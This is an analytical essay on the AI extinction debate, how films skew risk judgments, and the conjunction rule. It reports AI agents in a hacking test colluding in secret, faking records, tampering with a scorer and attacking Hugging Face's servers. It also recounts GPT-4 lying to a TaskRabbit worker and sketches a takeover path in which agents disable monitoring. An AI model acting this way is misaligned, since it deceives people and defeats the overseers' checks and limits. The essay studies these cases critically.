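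On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The warnings were covered very widely, and several writers replied that they were fantasy. Coxon had himself compared AI to science fiction, but as a reason for alarm. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* quotes him telling Fox News that the technology is "basically out of science fiction".

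The critics use the same comparison to reassure people. Marcus (2026) writes of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) also uses the word "fantasies" in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. In TIME's *Ted Chiang*, the science-fiction writer says that some of the more speculative discussion of AI risk has more in common with science fiction than with fact. Chiang can judge better than almost anyone whether an idea resembles science fiction, but his judgment establishes only the first of the three steps. None of these labels is evidence by itself, and an opponent who answered only the labels would miss most of what Marcus and Ball argue.

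#### Why people would say it anyway

Some critics offer debunking explanations of the warnings. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media and culture, argues that companies seeking vast investment need to sell an immensely powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He adds that the risks can be real even if the warnings also work as advertising. A debunking explanation can't rule this out, because having a motive to give a warning doesn't make the warning false.

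The sales explanation fits some speakers better than others. An executive with shares to sell has a motive to exaggerate what AI can do. But Coxon had just given up his job, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, and he doesn't see the warnings as purely cynical marketing.

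Ball's second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, gives an explanation that also covers sincere people. He argues that the AI industry has exploited a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. The industry now seems to believe the myth itself. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, AI stories repeat an even older pattern, the upheaval and paradise of Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world.

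These accounts may well explain why the public finds the warnings gripping. They help less in judging whether the warnings are true, because the same patterns fit dangers that everyone accepts. Nuclear war also resembles the end of the world in scripture, and brilliant men also built the weapons. Ball writes that the real counter-argument is about how the debate is framed, not the probabilities. If so, that argument is a reason to trust the industry's warnings less, but it doesn't support the article's title, which is a claim about what will happen.

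Marcus and Ball also object to the warnings' effects. Marcus thinks a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond by putting in more money. Ball thinks the warnings draw attention away from fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. If they are right, people have good reason to be careful about how they give such warnings, but a true warning could have the same effects.

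#### Doubts about the people giving the warnings

Ball's complaint about numbers is stronger. He says that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his 10 per cent, which seemed to him to come from thin air. Readers who cannot see how someone reached an estimate can judge it only by that person's past accuracy, and almost nobody has a record of forecasting extinction. That is a fair reason not to adopt Hubinger's figure, and an equally fair reason not to replace it with zero.

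Marcus accepts Coxon's account of what people at the AI companies believe, and defends him against personal attacks. But he doubts that people with technical expertise know enough about how the rest of the world works. A record of past errors is another reason to give a person's word less weight, though it doesn't weaken arguments that others can check for themselves. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest, but adds that a serial prophet of doom can still be right.

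#### Doubts about the mechanism

Grba's survey combines nearly every kind of objection. Some are about the people who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Grba describes them as mostly white, wealthy and male, and links their ideas to religion, science fiction and the interests of technology companies. Other objections would apply no matter who made the argument. Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, so they cannot reliably measure how close a machine is to surpassing people. Superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can check forecasts of it against earlier cases. He also sees no reason why software designed to pursue a fixed goal would invent the idea of domination and make that its ultimate purpose.

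The lack of precedents is a good argument against any confident probability estimate, including a very low one. The point about domination is a valid objection to the mechanism in stories where a machine wants power for its own sake, but it doesn't apply to Christiano's camera story, where the AI gathers influence only because that helps it fake footage that people will rate highly. Grba himself thinks engineers could plausibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems without adequate means of control, and then be unable to take them back.

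Grba also repeats a useful test from another critic. In many stories, he says, one can replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. When that is true, the story lacks a mechanism at that point, so the reader learns that something powerful will do something terrible, but not how. Although the test is based on resemblance to myth, it also finds real gaps like this one.

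A sceptic can reject an AI failure story without comparing it to fiction. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) says that he grew up on science fiction and loves it. He argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that people could fight back with other AIs if he is wrong. Both claims are about causes, so evidence can count for or against them.

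### Could a hostile AI kill everyone?

Marcus's main argument doesn't depend on the extinction story's resemblance to films about AI. Even if machines were superintelligent, trying to take over and impossible to unplug, he argues, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human being. He has never seen people who warn of extinction do this with any sophistication, and he thinks they know nothing about how wars work. The extinction scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the best attempt he knows, and he found it weak.

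Marcus took the same position in 2023, when Hürriyet Daily News' *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus* reported that he was not very concerned about extinction "because the scenarios are not that concrete". He doesn't dismiss the whole subject, however. He introduced *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, his review of the book, with the words "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

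Part of an answer comes from outside the group he criticises. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) how he and two colleagues tested what he calls a science-fiction cliché. They were sceptical, and their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They looked at three routes:

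- **Nuclear war.** Launching all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would be a catastrophe, but some people would most likely survive.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
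- **Heating the planet.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, if the AI could get them manufactured without anyone stopping it.

For any of these to work, the AI would need to aim to cause human extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer concluded that this would be immensely difficult but that it was "not absurd" to say it could happen. His team had examined the steps of a film-like story and found that only some of them clearly failed.

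Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that the RAND team concentrated on the wrong step. Once people had permanently lost control to an AI, it would not need a special weapon to cause extinction. Human governments have destroyed populations with simple technology, and the AI could take any amount of time, even billions of years.

How well this answers Marcus depends on the date. If an AI has unlimited time and nobody can ever regain control, the method hardly matters, and the question is whether the AI could gain that control. But Marcus was replying to Coxon, who spoke of the end of the decade. With four years to go, an AI would have to take control and also find a quick method, and Vermeer's work suggests that every quick method is very hard. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against claims of extinction by 2030 and weaker against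 claims of extinction at some point. It doesn't apply to failure stories that end in a lesser disaster.

### The Hugging Face attack

When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to an incident from two months earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each AI agent, a model that uses a computer to carry out long tasks, had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

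Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They divided up the work, and some persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained the ability to run commands on its servers.

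A few years earlier, a prediction that hundreds of AI agents would secretly organise themselves and break into a company would have sounded like the plot of a film. Someone who lowered its probability from 10 to 7 per cent for that reason would have raised their penalty under the logarithmic score only slightly, from 2.30 to 2.66, if the prediction came true. Lowering it to 1 per cent would have raised the penalty to 4.61, and ruling it out would have made the penalty infinite.

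The film would have got the motive wrong, though. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours they found a way to work out the hidden codes without breaking into anything, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. So they looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 7 per cent of the records investigators examined contained faked commands. Where the agents gave a reason for wanting to alter their records, it was to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI had never set up the check they expected, so the agents could have handed in the codes and passed.

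This is close to the mechanism of the ratings story in the first section, with software as the judge. The agents took over computers unrelated to their tasks because they hoped this would help their scores, so they didn't need the concept of domination that Grba thinks software would lack. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and more than 90 per cent of those already active on the message board joined it anyway, though at least one refused. That is some evidence that a system can understand what people value without acting on it, which bears on Franzen's expectation that a sufficiently intelligent AI would value humanity. But it is little evidence of how a far more capable AI would regard human survival.

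Ball draws the opposite lesson from the incident. Citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, he points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left a route to the internet. He says the company could have switched the agents off at any time if its staff had been paying attention. He objects to reports that the AI had "gone rogue" because they shift responsibility away from the company. He is right about responsibility, and people at Hugging Face did stop the attack by cutting off the agents' access. But the staff's inattention is part of how the failure happened, and many failure stories are about people who could have intervened but didn't notice in time.

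The incident proves that a film-like failure can happen outside fiction, but it cannot show what share of film-like stories come true. Suppose one person thinks 5 per cent of them do and another thinks 20 per cent. If they had picked a story at random beforehand and it had come true, the result would have favoured the second estimate by four to one. But people are discussing this story because it came true, and with so many stories in circulation, both people would have expected one to come true eventually. The incident is therefore hardly evidence for either estimate over the other.

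It is also hard to say how often AI agents would behave like this elsewhere. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could study only the events and questions they had agreed on with the company. They could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype never meant for release. There were too many records to read, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. A commenter on the LessWrong version of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argued that the test was partly to blame. It told the agents to hack and gave many of them impossible tasks, which is a well-known way to make AI systems cheat.

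Another reader there wrote that people had predicted such behaviour long ago, but only in broad outline. He had expected agents to pursue arbitrary goals deceptively and ruthlessly, but not to recruit others whose own chances were already spoiled. Even Cotra, one of the investigators, was surprised, having assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and were trying to steal the answers (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). A prediction deserves less credit for coming true if it was general enough to fit many possible events.

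Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident nevertheless felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then bring in newer models and disable the monitoring while the company handed over more of its work, until governments and armies depended on systems that the agents controlled. The July attack supports the early part of this story, since the agents cooperated in secret and learned to fake records, but the later steps need separate evidence. One commenter listed seven ways a takeover might happen, from engineered diseases to a sudden robot coup, and doubted that most of them would be possible within six months.

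## How films and novels shape which AI failures seem likely

Some people reject an AI failure story because they notice that it sounds like a film. Films can also make a failure seem more likely, and this effect is harder to notice because it can happen even to people who know the film is invented.

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* reports that when Yudkowsky tried to explain advanced AI, more than half the time people first asked about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In the *Terminator* series, a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war on 29 August 1997. Yudkowsky points out that viewers did not spend that day in fallout shelters. Even so, the films affected which dangers they thought of and what they asked about them.

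### From the screen to an estimate

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This works fairly well when the examples come from experience. If you can quickly name five friends with flu, flu is probably common. But the heuristic works badly with examples from films, because screenwriters choose events that are exciting, and exciting scenes are easy to remember.

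People also generalise from what they have seen on screen. Yudkowsky's example is the Borg, the part-human, part-machine villains in *Star Trek*. Just as someone who has seen three zebras expects the next one to be similar, a viewer who has seen three Borg expects people with computers connected to their brains to be cold and to walk with heavy steps. When someone proposes such a connection, the viewer asks whether the future will contain Borg. A better question is how anyone knows that the connection would make people less kind, since the Borg are fictional.

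Yudkowsky caught himself doing something similar. In a discussion about whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has the most advanced technology but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character. He could fairly have said that Vinge chose to write Tunç that way, for reasons that may or may not include what Vinge expected to happen. That would make the novel weak evidence of one thoughtful person's opinion. Often fiction is not even that, because science-fiction writers repeatedly say they are not trying to predict the future, as Westfahl (2009) explains in *Pitfalls of Prophecy*. The predictions that Arb scored came from the three writers' non-fiction, not their fiction.

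A film that comes to mind easily can also limit what people discuss. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, though they never told him it would be like *2001*. He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, which leaves out every other option. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* thinks of robot armies beating humans after a long struggle, then asks who would win and who ought to. Everyone may end up agreeing that the future won't be like *The Matrix* without asking what other kinds of AI people could build, or how much depends on how they build the first ones. Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowing other people's imagination is that people stop using their own.

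In the LessWrong discussion *Will the future be like 2001, or will it be like A.I.?*, some readers defended citing fiction. One compared a film reference to a compressed file, because mentioning *The Matrix* is quicker than explaining the idea of a simulated world, though the listener also picks up a lot that the speaker did not mean. Another thought that people who read no science fiction do worse, because they picture the future as the present with jetpacks and silver jumpsuits, while someone who has read a hundred different futures knows that there are many. A third had given a talk about machines that spread between the stars and destroy civilisations, a danger also found in a series of novels, and noticed that some listeners did not take it seriously. Mentioning fiction can therefore lead listeners to import assumptions from the story or to dismiss the danger.

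### Ten bits of evidence

Yudkowsky also argues in the essay that when there are a great many possible answers, most of the evidence is needed to pick out one that deserves attention, and comparatively little to confirm it.

The unit he uses is the bit. One bit of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds of a claim. Suppose AI development could turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and exactly one of them is like *The Matrix*. The odds of that outcome start at 1 to 1,023. Ten bits of evidence multiply the odds by 2 ten times over, which is 1,024:

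1/1,023 × 1,024 ≈ 1

The outcome now has about an even chance. The probability rises slowly at first and then quickly:

| Bits of evidence | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 13 | 89% |
| 17 | 99% |

A person who starts by asking "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" may settle on a probability of 10 per cent and feel cautious. But moving from 1 in 1,024 to 10 per cent requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 114, or nearly seven bits, and watching the film provides none. Yudkowsky uses much larger numbers, treating the *Matrix* scenario as a 100-bit claim that would need 98 bits of evidence to be worth considering. Even with that evidence, the odds would be only 1 to 4.

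This argument is strong against a particular film plot but weak against a general worry about AI. "AI systems escape their developers' control" could cover many of the 1,024 outcomes. If it covers 300, its probability is 29.3 per cent before anyone produces any evidence. If a critic then proves that the future can't be like *The Matrix*, and that was one of the 300, the probability falls to 299 out of 1,023, or 29.2 per cent. These figures only illustrate the reasoning, because real outcomes are not equally likely and nobody can list them all. Still, refuting the best-known film does little to refute the general worry, and supporters of that worry don't need to defend the film's plot, which would be very difficult.

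A story about AI failure can also come from reasoning about training rather than from a film. A researcher can work out which behaviour a training method rewards, then ask what other behaviour would earn the same reward.

### Good-story bias

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes a good-story bias. Much of what people hear about the future is fiction, so films, television and novels may shape their sense of which futures are realistic. If they do, people would overrate futures that make a good story, because those feel familiar. His example of a future that would make a poor film is humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and nobody to take its place. That may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but people who have never seen it on screen may find it far-fetched.

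To correct for good-story bias, Bostrom advises raising one's estimates of boring disasters and lowering one's estimates of dramatic ones, and he adds that this might raise the total. Suppose a reader gives a war against robots a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and gives each of four duller disasters 0.5 per cent, for a total of 7 per cent. If she then cuts the robot war to 2 per cent and raises each of the others to 2 per cent, her total becomes 10 per cent. A reader who took Bostrom's advice could therefore end up more worried, although critics usually bring up films to calm people down.

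Bostrom considers it extremely improbable that humans will be wiped out in a conventional war with robots of roughly human ability. But he puts a badly programmed superintelligence fourth in a rough ranking of ways intelligent life on Earth could end suddenly. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

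In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one arts and humanities expert says that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell "wonderful stories" in their books, which makes the subject easy to talk about but doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. If readers should distrust the vividness of Hollywood plots, they should also distrust that of philosophers' thought experiments.

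Bostrom doesn't measure good-story bias, and he describes the psychology of risk as "rather messy". He also doesn't say how large the correction should be, so a reader cannot tell whether to cut the estimated probability of a dramatic scenario by a tenth or by nine-tenths. The correction applies only to estimates based on intuition, not to test results.

### What a plot needs

A forecaster who isn't sure what will happen can spread probability over several outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky shows this with a parody in which a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. Every specific detail the novelist chooses, including the weapon, the hero and the ending, makes the whole story less probable.

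Other distortions are particular to science fiction. Yudkowsky refers to a list that the economist Robin Hanson posted in 2006, which came from John Cramer, a physicist who also writes novels. Cramer's main points were these:

- A technology that is too powerful spoils the suspense.
- The future has to stay recognisably like the present, with few radical changes, or readers get lost.
- A writer has to follow a handful of people, although real technological revolutions involve thousands.
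- No character can be much more intelligent than the author.

In a film, a screenwriter devises the AI's plans, so the AI makes mistakes that the hero can exploit. Writers also reduce a failure that would be spread across hundreds of companies to one machine in one laboratory.

The machine in films and novels is usually a villain. In Christiano's failure story, by contrast, no single system is to blame. Villains also need a motive that the audience can easily understand, such as hatred. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed no sign of hatred; they were trying to find out how a scorer worked.

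Films also often include a moment when the AI awakens. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning. But the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 grew during training, and nobody could say exactly when it began. Finally, a film needs a long fight so that the heroes can nearly lose and then recover. A disaster that is over in an afternoon leaves no time for this, and in a gradual one the heroes might never see a reason to start fighting. A film about a dull disaster, such as software that slowly becomes less truthful with its users, would struggle to find an audience.

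The stock plot can replace a better one in people's memories. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recalled being disappointed by the film *I, Robot* because the AI wanted to take over the world like any other villain, instead of following its programming. Another commenter pointed out that the AI was following its programming, which required it to protect people, and had concluded that this meant taking control of them. The first commenter had forgotten this reason for the takeover.

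#### When films make a danger look smaller

Someone who expects AI to fail as it does in films may be reassured when they don't see the signs those films show. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay published in Quanta Magazine in April 2026, argues that people fear a machine that wants something, not one that knows a lot. It cites Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who thinks an AI could care about surviving only if it had something like a body that it had to maintain. The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear AI systems tricking people to avoid being shut down, unless people tell them to.

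Di Paolo's argument covers machines that value their own existence, as many film villains do, but not systems that do harm for other reasons. Melanie Mitchell, whom the essay also quotes, says that a system with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role. Three months later, OpenAI's agents faked their records, which didn't require them to value their own existence.

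A machine could arguably resist being shut down without any such love. Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Mitchell replies that people don't work like that. Someone asked to fetch a coffee doesn't gather all the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them. A reader who thinks only of Skynet will miss this disagreement about how a capable system would behave.

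Films may also make people too confident that humanity would win a war with machines. Bostrom notes a bias towards happy endings in fiction about the end of the world, with exceptions such as *Dr. Strangelove*. Good-story bias may lead a viewer who has watched humanity beat the machines many times to think such a war more likely, but also to assume that people would have time to organise and a fair chance of winning.

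### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Real events can also come to resemble a plot as people retell them. In a well-known test that the Alignment Research Center ran before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the model told a human worker that it was not a robot. The center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, has published a transcript with some details removed.

Yuval Noah Harari, a historian and best-selling author, told the story in a September 2024 New York Times article, which Tony (2024) reproduces in *Yuval Noah Harari asks*. In Harari's version, GPT-4 had to overcome CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. It couldn't solve them, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to do it. The worker became suspicious and asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should make up an excuse and said it had a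 vision impairment. The worker was fooled and helped.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, the researchers told the model to hire a person to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher clicked and typed on its instructions.

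The worker opened the account, but when the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed giving the puzzle to a second copy of itself. A researcher replaced that line with a new one, written as though the model had thought of it: "I cannot solve Captchas. However my Tasker does know how to solve Captchas." The model then asked the worker for help, and he solved the puzzle. When a second puzzle appeared, he asked for the first time, with a laughing reaction, whether he was talking to a robot.

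| Part of the story | Transcript | Harari's article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of hiring someone | In the researchers' prompt | GPT-4 goes to TaskRabbit | Instruction dropped |
| Name, account and money | Supplied by the researchers | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Use of the website | A researcher clicks and types | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Getting stuck | A researcher rewrites one line of reasoning | Not mentioned | Dropped |
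| The worker's question | Asked with a laughing reaction | He "got suspicious" | Laugh dropped, suspicion added |
| Reasoning before the lie | Part of the model's usual routine | Experimenters ask for it at that point | Request added |
| The excuse | Written by the model | Written by the model | True |
| Result | Second answer arrives too late and the login fails | The worker is duped and helps solve the puzzle | Failure dropped |

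The missing details were nearly all things a human did, and without them GPT-4 seems to have thought of the plan and carried it out alone, as a film villain would. In the transcript, the worker had solved one puzzle before the lie, so he might well have solved the next one without it. The ending also became a success, although the puzzle had actually expired by the time the model submitted the worker's second answer. The model had already given him five stars and a 10 per cent tip, and the researcher stopped there to avoid bothering him further.

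But the most important part of Harari's story is true. The model wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" and then invented an excuse to fit the situation. The false name may have led it to hide what it was, and outsiders cannot check how far the opening prompt encouraged this, because the researchers withheld its exact wording. But the transcript marks the line that a human wrote, and the lie isn't marked as human-written. Quanta's essay plays this down by saying that a chatbot produces likely-sounding words, and that poor eyesight is a likely reason for a person to need help with a CAPTCHA. That may explain why the model chose this excuse, but the worker still received a false answer to a direct question.

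Harari says the test showed that GPT-4 had the equivalent of a "theory of mind", meaning that it could work out how things looked to the worker and use this to manipulate him. One well-chosen excuse is weak evidence for such a general ability. He also concludes that democracies should ban bots that pretend to be human, and this proposal relies only on the part of the story that is true. Harari doesn't simply expect the future to look like a film, either. Duncan writes in *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*, a review of Harari's book *Nexus*, which covers some of the same ground, that the threats AI poses are not the ones filmmakers visualise.

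Harari also wasn't the first to leave the researchers out. Quanta found that his version is nearly identical to the one in OpenAI's system card, the document in which the company describes a model's tests and risks. Joseph Cox, reporting on the system card for Vice, quotes the last line of that version, "The human then provides the results", which doesn't indicate that the login failed. The Telegraph reported in a headline that ChatGPT had posed as a blind person "to pass online anti-bot test". *Incident 498* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm done by AI, lists the worker among those harmed and carries an automatic label naming the AI as the main cause.

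Harari overstates GPT-4's independence. Quanta's own retelling makes the opposite error, portraying the model as more helpless than it was. Even after a correction in April 2026, it says that the humans stepped in when the AI "forgot what it was doing", but the transcript shows the model proposing a different way to get the puzzle solved.

The TaskRabbit case doesn't prove that films shaped how the story was retold. Anyone who shortens a six-page transcript to a paragraph will leave out most of the details, and the researchers' help is an obvious thing to cut. But the case does show that a true story can come to resemble a film plot without anyone inventing very much. To work out what an AI system did by itself, readers need to know what its operators told it to do and what they did for it. The Hugging Face attack is now better evidence of what AI systems do by themselves than the TaskRabbit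 test.

### Skynet and the climate

If films make some dangers easier to think about, they might also draw attention away from others. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that they do. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality that makes people treat a leader as superhuman. Agar and Vilaça extend the word to dangers, with Skynet as their main example. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which people are eager to save, while hardly anyone cares about the equally endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

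Agar and Vilaça combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If the pool can't grow, anyone who worries more about one thing must worry less about another. They conclude that people risk worrying too much about Skynet and too little about climate change, which people in rich countries experience mostly as bad weather and bumpy flights.

Their most useful contribution is a distinction between two kinds of cause that change how much people worry about a danger. An intrinsic cause gives people new evidence about the danger, while an extrinsic cause does not. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus destroys civilisation, made many people wonder whether this could happen. The series is an extrinsic cause because it contains no evidence that the fungus can infect people. A sound scientific paper reporting that related fungi had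 begun to infect mice would be an intrinsic cause. An extrinsic cause has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the odds.

Agar and Vilaça think ChatGPT was partly an intrinsic cause of increased worry about superintelligence, since its abilities were a reason to worry a bit more. They attribute the rest of the increase partly to films, which are an extrinsic cause. But they do not estimate how probable a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate nobody can say that people worry about it too much. An extrinsic cause can also bring worry closer to the right level. They accept this for *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about a sudden ice age. Climate scientists don't take the film seriously, but it made people more concerned about the climate. Skynet could likewise have brought worry about AI closer to the right level.

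Experiments can test whether worry about one danger displaces worry about another. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a closely related claim, which Ball also makes, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years and how much it would matter.

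The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no figure for that combination.

| Rating | Study 1 (scale 1–5) | Study 2 (scale 1–10) | Study 3 (scale 1–5) | Study 3 (scale 1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | +0.28 | – | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | +0.18 | – | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Immediate harm is likely | – | +0.36 | – | +0.07 |
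| Immediate harm would matter | – | −0.42 | – | +0.11 |

If people had a fixed amount of worry, the figures in the last three rows should all be negative, but only one is. That fall of 0.42 was of borderline statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The rise of 0.18 in the first study was clearly significant, so reading about extinction made those participants think AI more capable of immediate harm as well. The other changes in the last three rows could be due to chance. In the third study, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

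This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. It is weaker evidence against Agar and Vilaça. They were writing about climate change, whereas worries about two kinds of AI harm may well rise together because both involve AI. They were also writing about films that people have known for decades, while the participants read a few lines of text. And rating scales don't require people to prioritize, since someone can rate every danger highly and still have little time to act on them.

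Another finding casts doubt on how much stories like Skynet's move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action on AI, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see their own lives in the story. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They were writing before the warnings of September 2026, but up to then extinction, the danger familiar from films, seems to have moved people less than dangers without films about them.

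## What detailed scenarios can and cannot show

Researchers who want others to take an AI danger seriously sometimes write a story about one way it could happen, with dates, companies and a plot. The detail gives critics something specific to dispute. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, even though readers often find a more detailed version more believable.

### The conjunction rule

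Under the conjunction rule, several things together can never be more probable than any one of them alone. There can't be more left-handed plumbers than plumbers. Likewise, "a company loses control of an AI in 2029 after a faulty update" can't be more probable than "a company loses control of an AI", because every future that fits the longer claim also fits the shorter one.

To find the probability of a whole story, multiply the probabilities of its steps, taking each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

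P(story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before. A reader could find every step plausible, yet the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

Sceptics can misuse this calculation by forgetting that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose each of the ten steps has a 50 per cent chance on its own. Multiplying those figures gives about 0.1 per cent. But steps often go together, since a company that ignores one warning will probably ignore the next. If every step after the first has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all ten is 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19 per cent, nearly 200 times as high.

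The calculation also gives the probability of one story, which can be much less likely than its ending because a disaster may happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. If a plan to keep an AI safe needs ten things to go right, and each has a 90 per cent chance given that the earlier ones went right, the plan will fail about 65 per cent of the time, even if nobody can tell a convincing story about which part will fail.

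### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people's estimates follow the conjunction rule. They gave some people an outcome to judge and gave others the same outcome with a possible cause added. The flood question went to 245 students. The other two went to 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. All three questions were about 1983, and the table shows the geometric means of the estimates.

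| Outcome | Cause added | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

In every row the longer claim received the higher estimate, which breaks the rule. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people finding it more natural to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than to judge how likely both are. An invasion of Poland could easily have led to a break in relations, and thinking of this raises people's estimate of both events happening.

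Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students ranking possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman judged "killed one of his employees" less likely than "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". The second claim must be less probable, because he could have had other motives. Giving an AI a clear reason to deceive its developers may make a story more believable in the same way.

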